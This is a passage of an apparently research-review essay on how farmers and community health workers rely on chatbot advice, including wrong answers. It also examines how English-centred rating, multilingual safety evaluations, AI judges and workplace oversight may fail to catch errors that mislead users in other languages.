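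Farmers also judge advice by whether it matches what they already think, which is a less reliable check. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that trust in FarmerChat rises when its advice fits farmers' experience and the messages they have already heard. In *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot connected to soil sensors, farmers trusted advice that was precise and confirmed their intuition. Experience is often a good guide, but farmers who accept only advice they already agree with will reject the corrections they most need. Precision is a poor reason to trust advice unless it comes from real measurements.

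### Reliance on wrong answers

Ramjee and colleagues gave a chatbot, ASHABot, to 20 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise them. Over 107 days in 2024, the ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, of which 470 were voice recordings and 251 were typed. The rest were taps on suggested questions. At first the ASHAs tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer or checked its replies with other people. As it kept passing these tests, they checked less.

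The ASHAs may have missed some of the chatbot's mistakes. In a pilot, field workers judged 9 of its 299 answers to be wrong, or 3%. (It said "I don't know" to another 75 questions.) In the main study it answered 1,348 clinical questions, so at the same rate about 40 answers would have been wrong. The true number may be lower because the team fixed some problems after the pilot. But when the researchers interviewed 18 of the ASHAs, only one described answers that conflicted with what she knew, and the chatbot was right in both of her examples.

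This suggests that the ASHAs rarely noticed errors, but it doesn't show how often they relied on wrong answers, because nobody checked which of the 1,348 answers were wrong or what the ASHAs did with them. Some may have noticed a mistake and forgotten it, or kept quiet because the charity that ran the project had also given them their phones. The chatbot's "I don't know" replies may have made the ASHAs less alert to errors, since they took these replies as evidence that its other answers were correct.

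*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* did test wrong answers. Besides the storytelling and official voices, it included a neutral chatbot and one that quoted statistics about local ASHAs. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages and combine routine and ambiguous cases.

| Apparent source of the advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
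|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Statistic about local ASHAs | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The neutral chatbot comes closest to an AI voice with no known speaker. The ASHAs often trusted it, following more than half of its wrong advice. But the apparent source made a large difference. One ASHA said that if another ASHA in her area did something, "then I believe it must be right".

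The counts are small, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 94% and 8%. The official tone may have made the ASHAs more careful. Or the wording may have changed what the chatbot was claiming. In one wrong answer, it claimed that under health department guidelines, an ASHA should stop recommending a hospital birth if the family refuses. An ASHA who remembers her training can tell that this is false. In the matching story, it claimed that a fellow ASHA had stopped in that situation, which may well be true.

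If this explanation is right, an official voice protects people who know the official rules but could put patients who don't know them at risk. *From Effectiveness to Embedding*, a review of vaccination messages sent to phones in sub-Saharan Africa, reports that caregivers in Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso acted on messages more often when they thought a recognised health authority had sent them. Such caregivers would have little protection against a wrong message that sounded official.

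The experiment also tested readers, not listeners. The researchers read the instructions aloud but showed the advice as a picture of a WhatsApp chat, and only about eight of the 61 women had a middle-school education or less. Education did not significantly affect the results, but eight women are far too few to rule out an effect. The experiment does show that people who can read also judge a claim by who seems to be making it, so this habit is not unique to oral cultures.

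### Randomised trials

Randomised trials would give better evidence, but the largest trials of AI advice for farmers have not reported results. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a registered trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages that will run until March 2027. Researchers help farmers install the app in half of the villages and will compare farmers' knowledge, methods, harvests and incomes. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial of the same service, which farmers can use by voice, text or pictures. That trial ends in January 2028.

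Neither trial lists reliance on wrong answers as an outcome. If harvests improve, farmers must have acted on some good advice, but the average could hide losses among those who acted on bad advice. A Nigerian trial in 240 villages comes closer to measuring reliance because it measures both trust in the advice and spending on fertiliser (AEA RCT Registry, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*).

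A completed trial that did not involve AI shows that recorded voice lessons can change what farmers do. Grovermann (2026) tested telephone lessons on composting, mulching and pest control in southern Mali. According to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the trial covered 80 villages and offered seven lessons in Bambara over six weeks. Farmers did not need internet access or the ability to read. Those offered the lessons improved on awareness, confidence and use of the methods, with effects ranging from 12% to 97% depending on the outcome.

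So at least some farmers will act on advice they hear over the phone. But the advice was presumably sound, because experts had prepared the lessons with help from a Malian farmers' organisation, so the trial can't show whether the same farmers would have rejected bad advice.

### When someone else passes on the answer

Many people will never hear the chatbot directly, but will get its answers through someone else. In Kenya, each lead farmer supports 15 to 30 others. One ASHA played a spoken answer about protecting newborn babies from heat to 16 or 17 colleagues. Another used ASHABot to reassure two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. She showed them the answer and explained it, and both came for the injection the next morning.

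The two women were judging an ASHA they knew as much as they were judging a chatbot. She gave the answer a speaker with a reputation, which Ong's theory says an AI voice lacks. Whether an intermediary like her makes people safer depends on how many of the chatbot's mistakes she catches and how much more people believe her than they would believe the chatbot.

Suppose an ASHA passes on whatever she would follow herself, which in the experiment on apparent sources was about 85% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a patient acts on 50% of what an unfamiliar voice tells her and 90% of what the ASHA tells her. The patient then acts on these shares of the chatbot's answers:

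correct answers: 50% directly, 0.85 × 90% = 77% through the ASHA

wrong answers: 50% directly, 0.60 × 90% = 54% through the ASHA

The ASHA makes good advice much more effective and bad advice slightly more dangerous. If she caught 50% of the wrong answers instead of 40%, the patient would act on 45% of them and would be safer with both good and bad advice. Training intermediaries to notice errors could therefore do more good than persuading patients to trust the chatbot.

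Training will not be easy. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) summarises earlier research in which ASHAs often treated AI as infallible and widely misread even simple pictures meant to explain its diagnoses. Before using ASHABot, the ASHAs were told that it could be wrong and to ask their supervisors when in doubt, but some still overlooked the need to check important answers.

Checking with another person can also introduce a mistake. One of the two correct answers that an ASHA rejected was to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She thought people should take them at night after food, and her supervisor agreed. Supervisors may also ask a machine. In *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot*, 61 of 74 Indian nurse-midwives preferred to ask an older, keyword-based chatbot before asking their own supervisors. A patient may therefore hear the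 same machine's mistake from two people and think the second has independently confirmed what the first said.

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which government farming advisers review AI-written advice about pests before farmers receive it. In a survey of 36 farmers who had tried the service at workshops, respondents said this review increased their trust. They also asked for voice messages and for Twi. Their trust is justified only if the advisers catch the AI's errors, and a survey of farmers can't establish whether they do.

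Human checks also take time. When ASHABot could not answer a question, it asked several nurse-midwives and waited until at least three agreed. They agreed on only 19 questions, and the answers took more than two days on average. By then, most of the ASHAs had found an answer elsewhere.

Intermediaries also complicate research. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) tested several ways of conducting a survey, including AI voice calls, with 315 people in rural Hindi-speaking districts. ASHAs (community health workers) helped choose the voice, the dialect and the polite forms of address. Each local volunteer assisted 15 respondents, so a respondent's willingness to talk may have depended partly on the volunteer. The same problem would arise in studies that used helpers to find out whether people believe a chatbot.

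### Is it literacy, schooling, poverty or unfamiliarity?

People who cannot read often differ from readers in other ways. *FormBharo* (2026) reports that more than half of the women in the poorest fifth of India's population cannot read at all. Such women have usually spent less time at school and with smartphones. They may also be less able to afford a second opinion, so they might act on an answer they only half believe. Hazra and Serra-Garcia found weaker trust in AI among less educated people in rich countries, but this could likewise reflect income or experience as much as schooling.

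Current evidence suggests that people's judgments depend more on who seems to be speaking and on unfamiliarity with the technology than on literacy itself. Most of the ASHAs who accepted wrong advice could read, and those who imagined a person behind ASHABot had misunderstood the technology. Aribandi and colleagues' participants needed two or three attempts to get an answer but then managed without help, including a woman who had never used a phone. FormBharo also cites a 2009 experiment in which both literate and less literate people completed more tasks by speaking than by pressing telephone keys. That result concerns ease of use, but it shows that speech can benefit both groups.

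This judgment is tentative because no study described here gave the same right and wrong answers to readers and non-readers. Comparing graduates with people who have never been to school would not settle the question, because the two groups differ in schooling as well as reading. The invented percentages below show what share of wrong answers four groups might accept if only reading or only schooling made a difference.

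| Group | If only reading matters | If only schooling matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read, never went to school | 60% | 60% |
| Learned to read outside school | 40% | 60% |
| Went to school but cannot read | 60% | 40% |
| Went to school and can read | 40% | 40% |

Most comparisons include only the first and last groups, which differ by 20 points under either explanation. The two middle groups are harder to recruit. One consists of adults who learned to read from relatives or in religious classes, as many Vai did, and the other of people who left school unable to read a sentence. Researchers would need about 95 people in each group to detect a 20-point difference reliably if each person judged one wrong answer. They would also have to compare people with similar incomes and experience with phones.

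A stronger design would use an adult literacy programme that has more applicants than places. Researchers could randomly assign applicants to reading lessons, to equally long lessons on using a voice assistant, or to a waiting list. If only the reading lessons made people better at rejecting wrong answers, literacy would be the likely cause. If the voice lessons worked as well or better, unfamiliarity with voice assistants would explain more. Giving a random half of each group a small cash grant would show whether poverty affects how often people act on answers they doubt.

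Researchers could test the effect of listening by randomly assigning people who can read to receive the same answers as text or speech. Without this comparison, they could not tell whether non-readers behave differently because they cannot read or because they are listening. They should also vary whether the voice has a known sponsor and whether a helper is present. Participants should make a real choice, such as which of two seed treatments to take home, because rating an answer from one to five is a skill that people learn largely at school. Researchers should replace any bad treatment with a safe one.

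## What follows for safety tests and human oversight?

AI developers pay people to judge what their models write, and use the judgments to decide how a model should answer and whether it is safe to release. Most of these raters read the answers in English. If people who use a model in Japanese or Hausa believe or object to different things than these raters do, the model can satisfy the raters and still mislead those users. Developers and regulators therefore need to know which English results they have to test again in other languages.

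### Where raters' judgments enter

Raters read several answers to the same question and choose the one they like best. Developers use these choices, known as preference data, to train the model to give more answers of that kind. Raters also label outputs as safe or harmful, and developers use the labels to train filters and to score models before release. Much more rarely, researchers test whether people act on a model's wrong answers, as Rathi and colleagues did with their bilingual trivia game.

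Rathi and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that models are overconfident partly because raters prefer confident answers. If the raters who supply the preference data read English, the model learns how much confidence English readers like and may carry that level of confidence into other languages. The models in the bilingual study hedged more in Japanese than in English, so it doesn't carry over completely.

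Developers also lose information when they combine ratings. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers commonly settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. If seven raters find an answer harmless and three find it dangerous, the label is "safe", even if only those three come from the country where people will use the model.

### Who the raters are

Many English-speaking raters live outside the West, in Kenya, India or the Philippines, where outsourcing firms hire people who read English well. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that workers in poorer countries do much of the labelling behind AI but have little control over how others use it.

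A model's English ratings may include many Kenyan judgments, but that does not make them a good guide to how Kenyans who use the model in Kiswahili would judge it. A rater in Nairobi who passed a company's English test has probably spent longer at school than many of those users. She may also be following the company's written rules about what counts as harmful, in which case her labels reflect the company's views as well as her own.

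Researchers know more about the raters behind public datasets. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of chatbot conversations by people in the United States and India. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents ratings that 1,500 people gave after talking to 21 models. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in 21 countries how offensive they found comments from social media. The researchers used English comments and accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well, to copy the usual practice of having people from many countries label English text.

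Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the main successor to these datasets, Community Alignment, at Meta and described it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. An influential earlier dataset from Anthropic was entirely in English and came from 115 raters.

| Dataset | Raters | Where they come from | Language of the texts | What they judged |
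|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, larger set | 173 | United States and India | English | Whether 990 conversations were safe |
| DICES, smaller set | 123 | United States | English | Whether 350 conversations were safe |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | 99% English | How good each answer was |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 countries | English | How offensive 4,554 comments were |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 34% English | Which of four answers they preferred |

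None of these datasets covers people who cannot read or a language as poorly served as Hausa or Wolof. They also record whether raters liked an answer or found it harmful, but not whether they believed it, and raters can like an answer they suspect is wrong.

### How far ratings differ by country

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models in PRISM by how often participants preferred them. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this shift may be noise, because rankings from random samples of 100 participants were noisy and barely separated the top ten models. Part of the difference between regions may also reflect what people asked, because participants chose their own topics and some models did much better on controversial subjects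 than on everyday ones.

D3CODE is a better test because people in every region judged comments from the same collection. Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.14 among raters from sub-Saharan Africa and 0.10 between them and raters from elsewhere. Prabhakaran and colleagues' index divides agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders, so a result above 1 means that the group's members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Calculated from unrounded figures, the index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.00 for the region that includes China.

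Region therefore makes a difference, but a rater's region is a weak predictor of how she will label a particular comment, since agreement of 0.14 is only slightly better than chance. Agreement was low partly because the researchers picked half of the comments from those likely to divide people.

The divisions also did not separate the West from everyone else. For example, most raters in the North American, Latin American, Arab and Oceanian groups found a comment blaming feminism for transgender athletes offensive, while most in the Western European, African, Indian and East Asian groups did not. However, some comments had only three raters from each region, so one person could have changed a region's majority view.

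Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that the raters in sub-Saharan Africa understood the comments better. They may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, perhaps because they thought they could lose work. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat their low rate as a sign of reliable labels. Ratings of harm, like survey scores, can lack measurement invariance.

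Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries in the table, each reading in a local language (or, in India, Hindi or English). Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country, so hiring a few raters from each would miss most of this variation. The English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

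Raters also can't choose an answer they don't see. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. The same problem could arise with confidence. If all four answers sound certain, hiring more Japanese raters cannot teach the model to sound less certain.

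It is harder to say how far safety ratings differ between countries, because the DICES paper analyses only its American set and gives no figure for the gap between American and Indian raters. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asia, found that its annotators agreed strongly on what was clearly safe or clearly harmful, but much less on what was "sensitive". This suggests that a company with a small budget should spend it on extra raters for borderline cases, where one more rater is most likely to change the label.

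Some researchers hope to fit a model to each user instead of relying on national averages. *PRISM-X* (2026) explores this approach with real and simulated people. Personalized models might suit people's tastes better, but a model that learns what each person likes to hear could also become more convincing when it is wrong.

### Safety tests by government institutes

Government bodies have begun to test models jointly in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by nine of them, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Britain. They gave two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same requests in ten languages. Many of the requests were for help with something harmful, such as a crime or a breach of privacy. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

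On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English and stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The gaps were widest for jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these acceptably.

Privacy was an exception. English answers were acceptable less often than answers in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is safest in English. The institutes mostly ran each test once and had few annotators per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

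The exercise also showed the limits of translating English tests. One request was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But the Canadian annotators, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. A model that helped would have looked unsafe in the results without breaking Canadian law.

Translation remains popular because it is cheaper than writing new tests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which notes that safety research still concentrates on English, uses it to extend existing tests to more languages. For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), teams in six Asian countries wrote new tests instead. They thought of local dangers and offences, then paired a harmless question with a harmless photograph.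 One question is whether to pack an e-cigarette, which is illegal to bring into Singapore. Another is whether to give someone a clock, which is safe but offensive in Chinese culture because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. A translated American test would probably include neither question. The teams still wrote their questions in English first, so that they could compare countries, and then translated them.

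*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a third joint exercise, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) on English tasks and translations into eight other languages. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in all three exercises. Kenya, the only African member, labelled Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third, but they found no record of Kenya running the models in either. The same was true of Canada, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

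A test goes out of date with each new model, so an institute that can write tasks but not run them has to wait for someone else to repeat it.

The institutes mainly tested whether a model would produce something harmful, and did not test whether readers would believe something false. Vij and colleagues, for example, report more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, but nobody showed this text to ordinary speakers to see how they would respond. A model could therefore pass all of these tests and still mislead its users.

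### When an AI does the judging

Where human raters are scarce or expensive, testers often use another AI model to judge the answers. Vij and colleagues compared such a judge with their human annotators. Its ratings differed from theirs on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on 5% or less of the English ones.

Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

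Mistakes like this can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Japanese. The judge never flags a harmless answer, but it misses one in ten harmful answers in English and four in ten in Japanese. It will then report these rates of harm:

English: 20% × 0.9 = 18%

Japanese: 20% × 0.6 = 12%

Japanese users would seem to be safer, when in fact the judge was worse at its job.

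The amount of text available in a language does not fully predict where an AI judge will fail. Parrish and colleagues cite research that found low agreement between AI judges and people in lower-resource languages. Adan and colleagues report that judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the test of AI agents. But in the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, the judge did worst in Japanese, which has plenty of text, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. So testers need to check the judge again for each language and each kind of task.

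Adding more AI judges may not help. In *StereoTales* (2026), AI raters typically agreed with one another more than human raters did about how harmful a stereotype was. Models that learned from similar text can share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges gave conflicting verdicts on other questions, even in English. One judge called most answers in one category unsafe because the answers gave advice in regulated fields.

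Testers also cannot replace a survey of local people by telling an AI to answer as a local would, because the AI may miss differences between countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked professionals whether an AI's medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to them. Among medical professionals, 57% of Americans favoured adapting, compared with 47% of Spaniards and 35% of Germans. Models told to play professionals from these countries showed no such difference and mostly favoured consistency for all three.

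AI judges therefore need people to check them, and often very few people do. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), one native speaker per country, each with a university degree, checked the judge's verdicts on 100 harmful requests and 50 cultural scenarios. That is enough to notice a judge that doesn't work at all, but one graduate can't show how far other people in the country would agree.

### When English results can be reweighted

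Researchers can sometimes adjust an English result instead of running a new test. This works when the new population differs only in how many people belong to each group, such as graduates and non-graduates. The formula is:

expected reliance = sum over all groups of (reliance within the group × the group's share of the new population)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an English-language test graduates rely on wrong answers 30% of the time and non-graduates 50% of the time. Graduates make up 80% of the test's participants but only 20% of the people who will use the chatbot in Tagalog.

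English test: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

Tagalog users, reweighted: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%

Reweighting has raised the estimate by 12 points without anyone testing a single Tagalog speaker. But it assumes that graduates behave alike in both languages, and that other people do too. Suppose a later test finds that Tagalog-speaking graduates rely on wrong answers 40% of the time and other Tagalog speakers 65% of the time:

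Tagalog users, measured: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 65% = 60%

The original figure was 26 points too low, and reweighting corrected less than half of the error.

The bilingual experiment shows that this assumption can fail. The Japanese bilinguals relied more on marked answers in Japanese, even though the same people answered in both languages. Reweighting adjusts only for differences between people, so it would have predicted no difference between the languages and cannot correct for this effect.

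The formula also needs a reliance rate for every group. If everyone in the English test could read, there is no rate to multiply by the share of non-readers in the new population. A rate based on only a few people is only slightly better than none. If a company reweighted Li and Aral's results for a country where most adults left school early, the estimate would depend almost entirely on about 33 Americans.

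Reweighting is easiest to defend when the language and the format stay the same. A company could use it to apply findings from American readers to Kenyan readers of the same English answers, though the regional differences in D3CODE suggest that even this is risky.

A small local test can help show whether the assumption holds. The company might recruit Tagalog-speaking graduates, who are the easiest to find online. If they rely on wrong answers far more than 30% of the time, the reweighted figure is probably too low. If they match the English-speaking graduates, that is encouraging, but the company still has to guess how the other 80% of its users behave.

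### People who check AI output at work

Many organisations use AI on the condition that an employee checks its output. An insurance clerk might approve AI summaries of claims, or a moderator might review an AI's decisions to delete posts. But these people may accept the output without evaluating it, as most employees in the Melbourne survey said they had done.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on an AI system's output. It covers uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Companies that supply systems for these uses must make it possible for overseers to stay aware of this tendency in themselves.

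Making overseers aware of automation bias is sensible, but awareness is weak protection. Some health workers who used ASHABot overlooked important checks despite a warning. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, in any language. An employer could give its staff a training session in English, assign them to check output in Romanian, and reasonably believe it had dealt with automation bias.

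Translation can also hide signs that would have warned an overseer. Vij and colleagues reproduce a Telugu answer about a man in Yokohama that the annotators found incomprehensible. Apart from one very strange sentence, their rough English translation reads like a short biography of a film star. A Telugu speaker would have ignored the answer as nonsense, but an overseer who read only the English would have had little reason to suspect that the original was unusable.

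Conversely, an overseer reading a literal English translation might mistake a polite refusal for an offer to help. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid refusing requests directly because that would have seemed impolite. Translation can also distort hedges. Even in the climate panel's official Chinese report, "unlikely" became "impossible". A second overseer offers little protection if both read the same translation, because they will share its mistakes.

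Employers can test their overseers by mixing known errors into the normal work and counting how many the overseers catch. They should count separately for each language, and for overseers who read the original and those who read a translation. They also need to mix in correct answers that look suspicious, because otherwise an overseer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Someone has to remove the planted errors before the work reaches a customer.

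### What local tests cost

Testers can calibrate locally by measuring reliance in each language and using that result instead of an English figure. The number of participants they need depends mainly on how small a difference they want to detect.

The reliance rates for confident wording in the bilingual experiment, about 66% in English and 79% in Japanese, make a useful example. Suppose testers compare two separate groups of people and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgments they need in each group is:

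(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.663 × 0.337 + 0.789 × 0.211) ÷ (0.789 − 0.663)² ≈ 190

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle part measures how much individual answers vary, and the last part is the square of the gap. Because the gap is squared, small gaps take far more judgments to detect than large ones. Detecting a difference between 66% and 71% would take about 1,350 judgments per group. An employer would need only about 36 independent judgments per group to distinguish overseers who catch 80% of planted errors from overseers who catch 50%.

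Several judgments from one person are not independent, because a trusting person will tend to be trusting every time. Testers therefore have to multiply the total by this factor:

1 + (judgments per person − 1) × correlation between one person's judgments

If the correlation is 0.2 (an invented figure) and each person gives five judgments, the factor is 1.8. Testers then need about 340 judgments per group, from nearly 70 people. If each person gives 30 judgments, the factor is 6.8, and testers need about 1,300 judgments per group, from 43 people. Each added question reduces the number of people needed by less, and with this correlation testers need at least 38 people per group however many questions they ask.

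Testing the same people in both languages, as Rathi and colleagues did, takes fewer participants, but it excludes people who speak only one language.

Paying participants is a small part of the cost. Rathi and colleagues paid $16 an hour, so paying 70 people for a half-hour test would cost $560 per language. Zhang and colleagues paid their raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At the highest rate, the same test would cost $3,150 per language, or less than $160,000 for fifty languages, which is very little for a company that trains leading models.

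Other costs are harder to estimate. The government institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for their ten-language test, and native speakers had to check the translations. Cantonese needed heavy correction because the translation software kept slipping into Mandarin. To include people who cannot read or are not online, interviewers who speak their language have to find them in person. A reliance test needs far fewer translated questions than a safety test, but for a small language the first few dozen participants may cost more than hundreds in English.

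Testers can save money by not repeating every test for every model. They have to measure a model's error rate often because it changes with each release, but testing reliance once a year might be enough.

A test is worth its cost only if the result could change a decision. Suppose a chatbot gives Japanese users 100,000 confident but wrong answers a month. Users would act on about 66,000 of them at the English reliance rate and about 79,000 at the Japanese rate. The test is worth paying for if the higher figure would persuade the company to withhold answers about medicines until the model improves, but not if the company would release the same product either way.

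### The case for testing in English first

A company with a limited budget has good reasons to start in English. Raters are plentiful, AI judges seem to be more reliable, and researchers have years of earlier results for comparison. In the widely spoken languages tested so far, effects have often been in the same direction as in English, including those of hedges and, mostly, AI labels. Many multilingual people also use chatbots in English.

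In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people in 14 language groups read story summaries and chose between possible morals. They consistently preferred morals written by AI to those written by people. This is evidence that some responses to AI text transfer across languages, though the study used only five stories, and liking a moral is different from believing a claim.

The best argument for testing in English first is that a failure there gives the company something to fix immediately. If English readers often act on a model's wrong answers about medicines, the company should fix that before paying anyone to look for the same problem in Telugu.

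But passing a test in English is much weaker evidence about other languages. Models usually make more mistakes in low-resource languages, and readers have fewer ways to check them. A fix that worked in English may also work less well in other languages. For example, a company might add hedges until English readers became suitably careful, then release the model in Japanese, where readers may still rely on hedged answers. If tests in other languages come second, they are also the easiest to drop when a release date approaches.

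A reasonable policy is therefore to block a release if the model fails in English, but to require more than a pass in English before approving it for every language. The next languages to test should be those where many people will use the model, it makes many errors, and users have few sources to check its answers against. That would often put Hausa ahead of French, even though French raters are easier to find.

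For languages in which nobody has measured reliance, a test of a few dozen people is a good start. It could detect a difference of thirty points, which no one can yet rule out, though it would miss a difference of five. Developers should also give local institutes direct access to the models so that the institutes can repeat the test after each update.
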